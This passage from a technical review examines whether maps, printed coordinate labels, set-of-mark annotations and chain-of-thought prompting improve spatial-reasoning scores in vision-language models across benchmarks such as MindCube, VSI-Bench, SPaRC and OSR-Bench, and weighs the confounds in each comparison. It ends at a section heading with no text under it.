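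The clearest difference is in the questions. A model finds the closest object on a map by comparing a few distances, and the map's orientation doesn't matter. MindCube's questions about left and right require the model to rotate the map to match a camera's view.

The models also differ greatly in capability. *ViSRA* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ground-truth maps to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger relative of MindCube's 3B model, for 779 VSI-Bench questions. The maps used the same ten-by-ten format, but accuracy fell on six of the eight question types, including relative direction. So a supplied map does not reliably help on VSI-Bench, at least for a small model. The 779 questions shared 81 maps, so each map probably included many objects that a given question did not need, which may have added to the difficulty.

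MindCube's direct-answer condition allowed no written working, and the 3B model did much better with the map when it could reason first. The map prompt printed in *Thinking in Space* covers only the drawing step, so it is unclear how much working Gemini wrote before it chose an option. Question type and model capability seem more likely explanations than differences in the prompts. Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro a map for direction questions too would have helped to separate these two explanations.

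### Panoramic scenes

*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (2025) ran a much larger test, using 360-degree images of computer-generated rooms. It introduced OSR-Bench, which has about 153,000 questions, and compared eight frozen models with and without maps they had generated themselves. The map prompt closely follows the one for VSI-Bench. There are more than 23,000 standard questions of each kind, so the sampling margin would be below one point if the questions were independent. Many questions share a room, which makes the margin somewhat larger.

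| Model | Well-formed maps | Counting | Relative distance | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.5% | +3.3 | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | +5.1 | +4.8 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.6% | +6.0 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 92.4% | +6.7 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 79.2% | +2.3 | +4.5 | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.8% | +15.5 | +3.6 | −0.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 10.8% | +4.5 | +1.9 | −2.5 |
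| Janus-Pro-7B | 4.3% | +8.2 | +4.1 | −9.1 |

The last three columns show the change in percentage points when the model drew a map first. Every model counted better, which makes sense because listing each object's position is a way of counting. Direction scores fell for seven of the eight models, which fits the idea that a map is harder to use when the model has to rotate it. Map prompting became known for improving Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on relative distance, but here the model's accuracy on that task fell slightly.

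Good maps cannot explain all the gains. Janus-Pro-7B produced a well-formed map only 4.3% of the time, yet it improved on both counting and distance. A badly formatted map may still contain a useful list of objects, but the prompt also helped directly by naming every category in the room, which the prompt without a map did not do. Models relied heavily on the categories named in the prompt. When the researchers added objects that were not in the room to that list, every model mapped at least one of them in more than three quarters of the scenes.

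A prompt that asked for structured reasoning raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's counting score by 3.7 points when the model had no map. The gains were generally smaller with a map, so the map and the prompt seem to provide some of the same help. The exception was direction, where the prompt added 6.1 points with a map. That would bring the direction score to 13.5%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions.

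### Film clips and newer models

In *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration*, Miyazawa and Okuno (2026) tried map prompts with a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They were competing in a challenge at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, that involved answering questions about film clips. Their prompts encouraged the model to construct an internal map before answering. They found no consistent improvement on the 1,001 validation questions. They give no scores for these prompts, but repeated runs of the ordinary prompt had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a gain of less than a point would have been hard to detect.

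Film clips are also poorly suited to a floor plan. They cut between shots, and many of the questions concern height or depth, while a top-down grid has no vertical dimension. The baseline differed from the 2024 one because the newer model already reasoned before answering. Taking the most common of ten answers raised its accuracy from 68.41% to 72.73%, whereas voting among five answers had slightly lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on VSI-Bench.

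*CoCoSI* (2026) reports a more favourable result from having several copies of a frozen model build a map together. It reports consistent gains over prompting a single copy, with GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, on 500 questions from VSI-Bench and 500 from another spatial benchmark. The two setups differ in the number of model calls as well as the map, so the comparison doesn't show how much the map contributed.

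### Two worked examples

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly study trained models in *Map2Thought*, but they also gave frozen commercial models maps for a few questions. They say they chose these questions at random, and they print two of them. The model got both wrong without the map and right with it.

The first asks where a trash bin is for someone who stands by a backpack and faces a door. From the video frames alone, Gemini 3 Pro answered front-left. The new prompt supplied positions for the backpack (10, 12), the door (8, 5) and the bin (10, 15), along with the method of calculation. Subtracting the backpack's position gives a facing direction **f** = (−2, −7) and a target direction **t** = (0, 3). Then:

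*f*ₓ*t*ₓ + *f*ᵧ*t*ᵧ = −21, so the bin is behind

*f*ₓ*t*ᵧ − *f*ᵧ*t*ₓ = −6, so the bin is to the right

Gemini 3 Pro followed these steps and gave the expected answer, back-right. In the second example, GPT-5 Thinking used the frames to estimate the gap between a table and a radiator at 0.45 metres. Using the objects' positions and sizes in metres, it calculated 1.06 metres, close to the correct 1.1.

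These replies show only that the models can carry out a calculation they have been given, and neither calculation needs the video. Two examples are also little evidence of how often the method works. Even if both were chosen at random, a method that works only 22% of the time would succeed on both about 5% of the time.

The backpack question may also be ambiguous. Mou and colleagues criticize a VSI-Bench question with the same wording because a person could stand on either side of the backpack, so the answer could be back-right or back-left. Gemini's first answer was wrong in both cases. But if this is the same question, the supplied coordinates also resolved an ambiguity that the video leaves open.

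## Printing coordinates and labels on a puzzle board

Kaesberg and colleagues added letters and numbers to the drawing of a puzzle board, which is a lighter kind of help than a ground-truth map. They gave seven frozen open-weight models the same 500 puzzles several times, changing little except these labels. The largest model, Qwen 3.5 397B, solved 14.4% of the puzzles on the plain board and 48.4% on the most heavily labelled one.

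### The puzzles

The puzzles come from *SPaRC* (2025), a benchmark based on the video game *The Witness*. People solve 98% of them. The best model in the original study, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 15.8% from a written version of the board and 5.6% from a picture.

Each board has two to six cells per side. The model must draw a line along the edges of the cells, from a large circle on the border to a rounded exit, without visiting any point twice. Symbols restrict the route. For example, the line must pass through every dot and separate squares of different colours into different regions. If a cell has two triangles, the line must run along exactly two of its sides. Other symbols specify the exact shape of the region around them.

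The model gives its line as a list of coordinates, starting from (0, 0) at the top left. The numbering counts both the cells and the lines between them, so the next crossing is two steps away. A point with two odd coordinates is the inside of a cell, where the line may not go. Suppose the top-left cell, (1, 1), holds a red square and every other square on the board is blue. If the start is at (2, 0) and the exit at (0, 2), this path solves the puzzle:

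(2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2), (0, 2)

A model that finds this route but miscounts the columns by one will write (3, 0), (3, 1) and so on. The written path misses the start and passes through the inside of a cell, so the model scores the same as one that could not work out how to separate the colours.

The answer is a whole path, so guessing almost never succeeds. A large gain therefore can't come from a change in which option the model tends to pick, as it could in MindCube.

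### Five new drawings of each board

The simplest change puts the letters S and E on the start and exit. Another puts row and column numbers along the borders (axis labels), and a third board has both. The cell-coordinate board prints the coordinates of each position inside the board. The word board also replaces the symbols with words, so a picture of a star becomes "star". The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, and its last column is for a text-only version.

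| Model | Plain | S and E | Axis labels | Both | Cell coordinates | Words | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.4 | 32.6 | 16.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 8.2 | 23.0 | 12.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.2 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 16.6 |
| GLM 4.6V | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
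| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

On the same puzzles, Qwen 3.5 397B gained 34 points between the two boards (95% interval: 29 to 39). Gemma 3 and Mistral Small solved at most three puzzles on any board, so their gains are too small to distinguish from zero.

When the board has an S and an E, the longer of the two solving prompts in the paper's appendix also mentions those letters, so the prompt differs as well as the drawing. This confounds the comparison, though a few words about two letters are unlikely to account for much of a 34-point gain.

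The three strongest models all did better on each of the three most heavily labelled pictures of the board than on the text version, even though the text poses no visual problem. Kaesberg and colleagues point out that a picture keeps the two-dimensional layout, which text flattens into a sequence.

### The marks that mattered most

For Qwen 3.5 397B, the letters alone added 18.2 points and the axis labels alone added 2.4, but the two together added 31.4. The other two strong models also gained more from both together than the sum of their gains from each alone. This makes sense because the model has to find the exit and give the right numbers for it, and getting either wrong fails the whole puzzle.

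Once the coordinates were in place, further changes added little. Replacing the symbols with words changed the scores of the four best models by between −2.4 and +1.2 points, which is within sampling error. This suggests that difficulty recognising symbols was not limiting these models when they had coordinates.

That is a little surprising. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) had three frontier models transcribe 15-by-15 grids, and the models located text characters much more accurately than plain filled squares. But the cell-coordinate board already has text throughout, so if text helps models locate cells, that benefit may have come when the coordinates were added.

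An extra test on the three strongest models separates the axis labels from the lines and margin that come with them. The table gives the change from the plain board in percentage points:

| Added to the board | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lines only | +2.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Lines and blank margin | −0.6 | −6.0 | −10.0 |
| Lines and labelled margin | +7.6 | +3.8 | +2.4 |

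Adding a blank margin reduced the largest model's correct answers by more than two thirds, even though the margin covers none of the board. The models seem to have counted the empty band as part of the board. With the blank margin, 17% to 46% of the start and exit positions they gave were one step off, compared with 4% to 5% when the margin had labels. This result, which no theory of planning would predict, is perhaps the study's clearest evidence that the plain-board score depends on counting rows and columns.

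### Where the errors moved

Kaesberg and colleagues also checked four basic properties of every path, whether or not it solved the puzzle. These figures are averages over all seven models, and the last row averages the scores in the first table.

| Share of paths | Plain board | Cell coordinates or words | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right start and exit | 11.8% | about 90% | 97.2% |
| No jumps | 68.2% | about 76% | 85.1% |
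| No point visited twice | 84–88% | 84–88% | 89.8% |
| Never enters a cell | 60–68% | 60–68% | 52.9% |
| All four ("fully valid") | 8.9% | about 48% | 46.7% |
| Puzzle solved | 3.7% | about 18% | 14.8% |

Nearly all the improvement is in the endpoints. This gain is close to automatic, since a model can read the start position off a label instead of working it out. The fourth property, which the paper calls "No Rule Violation", only covers whether the line stays out of the cells, and it shows no clear trend across the boards. None of the four properties covers the puzzle's rules about colours, triangles and shapes.

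The last two rows give an indirect measure of how well the models handled those rules. About 41% of the fully valid paths solved the puzzle on the plain board, compared with about 38% on the labelled boards. The models drew many more valid paths with labels, but a valid path was no more likely to be a solution. We would expect this if the labels helped the models read the board but didn't change how well they followed the rules. The comparison is rough, because the additional valid paths may have come from weaker models or harder puzzles. The share was about 32% for the text version, so the models seem to have done better with pictures than with text because they satisfied the symbols more often, not because they were better at drawing a legal line.

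In a separate test, the models transcribed each board into symbol codes without solving it. On the plain board, Qwen 3.5 397B recognised 48% of the exits and 21% of the gaps, and mistook most of the others for ordinary stretches of line. On the word board, it recognised every exit and gap. Gemma 4 31B's average accuracy on symbols rose from 85.4% on the plain board to 97.0% on the word board.

Across models and boards, the share of boards transcribed perfectly correlates strongly with the share of puzzles solved (*r* = 0.96). Average accuracy per symbol correlates much less strongly (*r* = 0.51), which makes sense because one misread symbol can ruin a solution. Kaesberg and colleagues treat better perception as an important reason the labels raise scores, but note that a more capable model would be better at both transcribing boards and solving puzzles anyway.

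In the same data, however, Qwen 3.5 397B transcribed the symbols less accurately with letters and axis labels than on the plain board, but solved three times as many puzzles. Evidently, finding the endpoints and numbering positions correctly mattered more than naming every symbol.

### Damaged boards and harder puzzles

If printed coordinates make up for a model's poor reading of the board, they should protect it when the picture gets worse. The researchers tested this by reducing the contrast or resolution or rotating the board, with and without printed coordinates. Compared with the clean cell-coordinate board, Qwen 3.5 397B lost 2.0 points with low contrast, 0.4 with low resolution and 9.0 with rotation. Gemma 4 31B lost 3.4 points with low contrast, gained 0.6 with low resolution and lost 3.8 with rotation.

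The small losses under low contrast and low resolution are weaker evidence than they look, because these changes hardly affected the models on boards without coordinates either. That left little loss for the coordinates to prevent. Rotation did hurt the models, and on rotated boards the coordinates made symbol recognition worse. The share of boards on which Qwen 3.5 397B got every symbol right fell by 33.4 percentage points when the board and its coordinates were rotated.

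SPaRC grades its puzzles for difficulty from 1 to 5, and on the word board every model's accuracy fell with each level, most sharply at levels 4 and 5. The drop may not be due to the models' planning alone, because the grades take into account the size of the grid and the number of symbols, which make a board harder to read as well as harder to solve. People still solve 94.5% of the level 5 puzzles.

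### Planning or reading the board

On the same set of puzzles and with the same weights, Qwen 3.5 397B solved 72 (14.4%) on the plain board and 242 on the word board. The labels didn't tell it which way to go, so it must have found the routes itself. It was therefore able to plan solutions to at least 170 of the puzzles it failed on the plain board, and the 14.4% score greatly understated its planning ability.

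Both Qwen models typically wrote more than 20,000 tokens per puzzle on the plain board, but this long reasoning did not close the gap. Gemma 4 31B wrote fewer than 4,000 and gained 24 points from the labels. The labels also made the puzzles easier to learn from. Reinforcement learning changed the scores of two small Qwen models by less than a point on the plain board, but raised them by 3.8 and 4.6 points on the word board.

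A failure on the word board is not necessarily a failure of planning, because the model may still have misread something. Kaesberg and colleagues do not claim that their boards separate perception from planning, and they limit their claims to this benchmark. Each mark makes explicit something the task requires, so the gains are partly built into the design. The marks were also added cumulatively, so the gain credited to each one depends on the order.

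"Reading the board" covers two skills, seeing where something is and writing its position as numbers. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, tested the second skill on 200 photographs. The model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had to choose which of nine parts of the picture an object was in. It was right 68.5% of the time when the options were English phrases and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates for the same nine places. With coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999, which its developers had used in training, it scored 59.5%. SPaRC's numbering, which counts lines as well as cells, is unusual, and a model could easily see the exit and still give the wrong coordinates for it. Axis labels show the model both the numbering convention and the position.

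*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) later used the same method to test seven models on other games, including mazes and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. Every board came as a picture and as text. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly gave the row and column of a marked cell 23.3% of the time from the plain picture, 75.4% with labels on the border and 83.3% from text. The labels raised its success in mazes from 13.8% to 38.7%. In Sokoban, with an updated board after every few moves, they raised it from 5.8% to 18.7%. Training only the model's vision components to read boards, with its language model frozen, had a similar effect in Sokoban (20.4%). These similar results strengthen the case that the language model could already plan better than its scores from pictures suggested.

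Other models had a different main weakness. Labels raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's accuracy at locating cells from 29.6% to 88.8%, but the model solved almost no Sokoban levels even from text. It could apply the rules to a single move, predicting 98.3% of moves correctly when given the contents of the next two cells, but not to a whole board. A similar weakness may explain why the two SPaRC models stayed near zero. Similarly, *VeriWorld* (2026) reports that larger and clearer index labels in a simulated 3D kitchen helped only the models that already had the necessary spatial skill.

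None of the seven models in SPaRC was a closed frontier model. Zhang and colleagues tested two, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that planning was their main limit. When writing out a whole Sokoban solution at once, GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of levels from pictures and 66.2% from text, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2% and 80.0%. For these models, a score on an ordinary board mostly measures planning, but this can change with the artwork. On mazes in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of cells, and adding labels raised this to 88.8%.

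### Marks on photographs

*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work. Photographs have no underlying grid to print, so the method used a separate vision model to divide each photograph into regions, then printed a number on each region. GPT-4V could then answer a request for "the laptop behind the beer bottle" with a number. On 177 such phrases from 100 photographs, its accuracy rose from 25.7% to 86.4%.

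This comparison is much less controlled than the one with puzzles. Without the marks, GPT-4V had to write the coordinates of a box around the object, whereas with them it only had to choose among regions that another model had outlined. Judging by Frontera Del Valle's results, the change from coordinates to labels could account for much of the gain by itself. The quality of the outlines also mattered, since correct outlines from human annotators raised the score from 75.6 to 90.1 in a related test of how well the chosen region matched the object. Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly use the marks.

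Marks can also remove the hard part of a task. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at finding the right element in a screenshot rose from 30% to 87% when only the target and one wrong candidate were marked. The model no longer had to search the screen, and according to the paper, the two conditions are not the same task.

*Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models* (2024) laid a grid of dots labelled with coordinates over the whole picture, an approach closer to SPaRC's axis labels. The grid improved GPT-4V's results on several tasks, but in crowded scenes the model sometimes linked an object to the wrong dot. Later results with grids are mixed. In *SketchVLM* (2026), a coordinate grid helped one model annotate images and hindered another. *Panoramic Affordance Prediction* (2026) found that thin grid lines helped a model locate things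 in panoramic images, but tinting the cells different colours lowered its scores, probably because the tint hid the objects' real colours.

*SEER* (2026), the most careful test on photographs, found almost no benefit from the labels themselves. It covers questions about how two objects in a photograph relate in space. Its procedure has the model locate both objects, then crops the picture around them and labels each one. Cropping helped on both collections of photographs, but adding the labels then changed accuracy by only +0.27 points on one and −0.73 on the other. Instructions about labels, without any labels in the picture, did not change overall accuracy.

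Whether marks help seems to depend on what the task requires. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, drew simple scenes with and without marks, keeping the question and answer fixed. When five models counted shapes, numbering the shapes raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average, shading them raised it by only 1.7, and grid lines lowered it by 4.1. These differences suggest that adding structure is not enough by itself. Numbers suit counting because they let the model keep track of which shapes it has already counted. On the unmarked pictures, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its replies, while GPT-5.4 mini rarely did. Gemini also gained less from the printed numbers.

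The appearance of the marks can matter as much as their purpose. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on questions about points marked in photographs, such as which point is closer to the camera. They used 16 styles of marker, changing the colour, size, shape or position of the label. Accuracy shifted by as much as 21%, and no style was best for every model. On one small set of depth questions, replacing circles with squares lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 76.5% to 63.5%. A 13-point gain measured with one style of mark could therefore disappear with another. SPaRC's 34-point gain is larger than any of these shifts, but Kaesberg and colleagues drew each kind of label in only one style.

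## Step-by-step prompting across thirteen benchmarks

Written reasoning is the easiest scaffold to test widely, because it needs no map, extra views or labelled pictures. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested it on seventeen models and thirteen spatial benchmarks in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. Most models scored lower when they had to reason in writing before answering, usually by about three points or less.

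### One question format and two prompts

Seven of the benchmarks mainly test relations within a single picture, such as which of two objects is on the left. The other six, including the 1,050-question MindCube-Tiny, involve depth, several views or motion. Every question is multiple choice and has the same layout.

The base prompt tells the model that it is a spatial-reasoning assistant that solves the user's question. The chain-of-thought prompt adds only an instruction to write the thinking process between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The base prompt does not forbid reasoning, unlike MindCube's direct-answer prompt, which allows only the chosen option. A model that explains its reasoning without being asked could therefore do so under both prompts, which would make the measured effect of step-by-step reasoning too small.

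A separate language model read each reply and identified the chosen option. If it found no clear choice, the reply counted as wrong.

| Model | Base prompt | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52% | 55.95% | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.81% | 42.23% | −0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
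| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.33% | 37.18% | −1.15 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.07% | 65.43% | −0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40% | 67.79% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

(The last four GPT models are additions to the seventeen, and the table omits eight models trained to reason, which come up below.)

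Chain-of-thought prompting lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. The largest loss, from 83.78% to 76.09%, was on the 3D part of CV-Bench, which covers depth and distance. The clearest exception is 3DSRBench, a set of about 5,200 questions on the location and orientation of objects in three dimensions. All three Qwen2.5 models gained between 1.3 and 1.9 points on it and GPT-4o gained 1.4, but both InternVL models lost more than three.

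These averages give every benchmark equal weight, although one has only 150 questions. If each question counted equally, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss would shrink from 3.0 points to about 1.8, because 3DSRBench contains almost a third of the questions.

### Scores that may not measure spatial reasoning

InternVL3-8B may never have received the pictures. It scored 40.39% on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes, whereas *InternVL3* (2025) reports 70.8%. On several other benchmarks, its scores nearly matched those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a gray one (51.19% against 51.10% on 3DSRBench, for example). Its small loss from chain of thought is therefore weak evidence about how it reasons over images.

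The largest loss in the table is also doubtful. With chain of thought, InternVL3.5-38B fell from 30.60% to 12.70% on MMSI-Bench, where guessing would score 25%. A score that far below guessing probably means many replies contained no choice the scoring model could recognise. InternVL3.5-38B also lost almost 16 points on MindCube. Without these two benchmarks, its average loss is about 2.2 points instead of 4.5.

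GThinker, one of the eight models made by further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write out its reasoning, is a more extreme case. It averaged 62.52% with the thinking prompt from its training and 39.38% with the base prompt, a fall of 23 points. In a printed example, it responds to a question about which item is larger with a marker that opens a tool call, then writes blank lines until it reaches the length limit. Kancheti and colleagues attribute the fall to such malformed replies.

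GThinker's average fell 23 points when the prompt changed because the model lost the format in which it had learned to answer, not its ability to compare two objects. The gap therefore does not show how much written reasoning helps the model. Smaller changes in wording matter too. With the generic thinking prompt, GThinker scored 59.57%, about three points lower than with its own, a difference as large as the whole effect of chain of thought on the base model.

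### Models trained to reason

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.68% with the base prompt. Of the eight reasoning-trained models built on it, seven scored lower than this with their own thinking prompts, and only Vision-G1 scored higher, at 63.26%. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that reasoning training has not produced general spatial ability in these models.

The count exaggerates how lopsided the result is, since GThinker and another model, ThinkLite, scored less than 0.2 points below the base model. The comparison also changes both the training and whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. When the base model also reasons in writing, it scores 59.68%, and six of the eight trained models score higher. Training seems to have recovered much of the accuracy lost to written reasoning without adding much beyond that.

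Six of the eight also scored 0.1 to 1.8 points higher with the base prompt than with their own thinking prompt. Five of the eight scored between 62.1% and 62.9% with the base prompt, almost the same as the model they started from.

### The GPT models

For the five GPT models, chain of thought changed the average by −1.23 to +0.50 points. These changes may be small because stronger models reason more accurately, but GPT-5 and its smaller versions probably still used their built-in reasoning with the base prompt.

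Kancheti and colleagues suggest that concise reasoning protects these models, since GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking about 3,600. GPT-5-mini's count probably leaves out its internal reasoning, which OpenAI does not show in full.

### Questions about a gray picture

To find out how much the models rely on the images, the researchers replaced each image with a plain gray one of the same size and left the question unchanged. They call this the No-Image test. In a second version, No-Image++, they added the option "Cannot determine from the image" and counted it as the correct answer.

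| Model and prompt | Real pictures | No-Image | No-Image++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base prompt | 62.68% | 38.59% | 76.41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chain of thought | 59.68% | 37.45% | 43.40% |
| GThinker | 62.52% | 44.17% | 5.55% |
| Vision-G1 | 63.26% | 44.46% | 25.28% |
| ThinkLite | 62.61% | 42.48% | 36.00% |
| VL-Rethinker | 60.99% | 41.26% | 47.73% |
| ViGoRL | 60.68% | 43.18% | 30.95% |
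| TreeVGR | 61.11% | 41.91% | 11.35% |
| Vision-R1 | 58.86% | 41.15% | 7.29% |
| R1-Onevision | 46.88% | 28.10% | 11.22% |
| Random guessing | | 38.83% | |

GThinker scored 44.17% with gray images, more than five points above random guessing, so it must have got some answers from the wording of the questions and options, or from patterns in which answers are common. On MindCube, it scored slightly higher with gray images (40.95%) than with the photographs (40.16%). Across all the benchmarks, though, the real images raised its score by 18 points, so the test does not show that the model ignores images.

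The test also doesn't show that the base model depends less on such shortcuts. A model that doesn't choose an answer gets no credit in the No-Image test, while one that always guesses gets about 39%. On OmniSpatial, one of the benchmarks, the base model scored 15.26% with gray images, well below the 25% expected from guessing, most likely because it often didn't choose an answer. Some of the gap between GThinker and its base model may therefore exist because GThinker guesses more often.

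Models can learn a lot from question text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading image models and, on average, the radiologists. A model trained on spatial questions could similarly pick up patterns in the question text.

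No-Image++ replaces the picture with a gray image and gives a model credit for answering "Cannot determine." With the same weights, image and options, chain-of-thought prompting cut the base model's share of "Cannot determine" answers from 76.41% under the base prompt to 43.40%. In one printed example of this failure, ViGoRL was asked where a cave is relative to some trees. It described an entrance at the bottom of the blank image, gave coordinates for it and answered that the cave is below the trees.

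Some of the instructions, however, worked against the correct answer. The prompt for OmniSpatial questions forbids refusals and calls for the most plausible option if the model is uncertain. ViGoRL's own thinking prompt calls for the most relevant option when the answer is unclear. It also calls for the text of the chosen option without its letter, and the published scoring instructions require a score of zero for a reply such as "Cannot determine". If the researchers kept that rule for No-Image++, some correct replies may have counted as wrong.

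Asadi and colleagues found that, when no image was provided, GPT-5.1 scored lower if told to guess without one than if the question was worded as though an image were there.

No-Image++ shows that asking this base model to reason first makes it more likely to answer a question it has no means of answering. Kancheti and colleagues present the test as identifying the mechanism behind the losses on real pictures, but it does not establish that invented details cause the model's errors when a real picture is present. It would help to offer "Cannot determine" with the real pictures too. If chain of thought also made the model choose that option less often there, where the option is wrong, part of the No-Image++ effect would be a general tendency to answer rather than decline. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tests more directly whether the model relies on its written text instead of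 the picture, by changing the picture after the model has written its reasoning.

### The conflict over MindCube

Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on MindCube-Tiny. Kancheti and colleagues found that it lowered the scores of both the 3B and 7B versions, so model size does not explain the conflicting results. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) also found losses for both versions.

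| Study | Model | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3B | 37.81% | 40.48% | +2.67 |
| Kancheti and colleagues | 3B | 43.71% | 40.38% | −3.33 |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* | 3B | 43.08% | 39.23% | −3.85 |
| Kancheti and colleagues | 7B | 35.11% | 30.83% | −4.28 |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* | 7B | 34.81% | 32.50% | −2.31 |

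The three studies report similar scores for the 3B model when it reasons in writing, from 39.23% to 40.48%. Their baseline scores, without written reasoning, differ by five to six points, which mostly explains why reasoning appears to help in some studies and not in others.

The questions are unlikely to explain that gap. Kancheti and colleagues used a set the same size as the original, and the percentages in the third study imply 1,040 questions, ten fewer than the original. The prompts differ more. MindCube's direct-answer prompt forbids any explanation and also requires tags around the chosen option, but the base prompt of Kancheti and colleagues doesn't require tags. They also put their thinking instruction in the system prompt (general instructions that precede the question), whereas MindCube includes its instruction in the question.

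Software settings, image size or answer extraction could matter too, as with the two conflicting baselines in the MindCube paper. Any of these might have lowered the 3B model's score in the original direct-answer condition. Running both direct prompts with the same software and scoring method would show whether the wording is responsible.

The 7B model's loss is easier to accept because two studies found it independently, but it may have little to do with spatial reasoning. With chain of thought, the model scores at or below the level of guessing, about 32%, and chain of thought lowered its score almost as much with gray images (4.1 points) as with the photographs (4.3).

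In the third study, chain of thought lowered the MindCube scores of all six open models, by 0.8 to 7.4 points. It slightly raised the scores of five of the six proprietary models but lowered Grok 4's by five points. Across the other benchmarks with direct-answer prompts, the study found no consistent trend.

### Evidence from newer models

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a room would look after a change, such as moving a chair or rotating the whole layout. It compares chain of thought with direct answers in six models and finds no consistent benefit. An average over all the questions would hide gains and losses on different types of question. Chain of thought helped Qwen3.7-Plus with rotations of the whole room but hurt it on unchanged rooms and on changes to single objects. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B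 showed the reverse pattern.

*VIEW2SPACE* (2026), which tests reasoning across several views of a scene, also reports no consistent gain from step-by-step prompting. When models were made to reason this way, their traces were often long and repetitive, and many ended with a wrong answer or none. A model that gives no answer gets no credit, even if it interpreted the scene correctly. GThinker lost credit in a similar way when it produced blank lines.

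Other evidence favours reasoning. In *Thinking in Structures* (2026), the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-30B beat the "Instruct" version on most tasks, but the two versions have different weights, so the result reflects training as well as the longer replies. When the same study varied only the thinking setting of Gemini 3 Pro, the higher setting improved results on most tasks but worsened them on volume and on questions that required several views.

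The largest gains are in *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), where models solved 125 interactive spatial puzzles by clicking and dragging. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate from 29.6% to 74.4%, GPT-6 Sol's from 28.8% to 52.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting. With 125 puzzles, the sampling margin on one score is up to about nine points, so the first two gains are too large to be sampling noise.

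These puzzles differ from the thirteen benchmarks in ways that favour reasoning. Many require a plan of several moves, and the model receives a new screenshot after each action. The setting also controls reasoning that developers trained into the model, while chain-of-thought prompting requires written steps that some models were never trained to produce. The losses Kancheti and colleagues measured are therefore good evidence about short spatial questions and the open models of 2025, but they do not show that reasoning in words is generally unsuited to spatial tasks.

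## Gains that survive when the image is removed

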